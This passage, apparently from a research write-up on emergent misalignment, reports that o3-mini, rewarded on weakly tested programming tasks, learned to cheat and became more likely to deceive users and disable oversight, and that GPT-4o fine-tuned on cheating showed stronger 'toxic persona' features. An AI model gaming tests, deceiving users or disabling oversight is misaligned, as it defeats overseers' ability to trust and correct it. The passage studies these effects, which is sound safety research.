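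The result was different in a more realistic case, where o3-mini learned to cheat on programming tasks by exploiting weak tests. It gave no misaligned answers on the main evaluation, but it became more likely to deceive users and to disable oversight. The toxic persona feature was more active in a version of GPT-4o that had also learned to cheat, but from examples rather than rewards.

The SAE comparisons all used GPT-4o, so they don't show that rewards strengthen the same features in o3-mini. Li and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, as did Zhang and colleagues. An SAE trained on a reasoning model and applied to its checkpoints during reinforcement learning could show whether persona features strengthen before the model's answers change.
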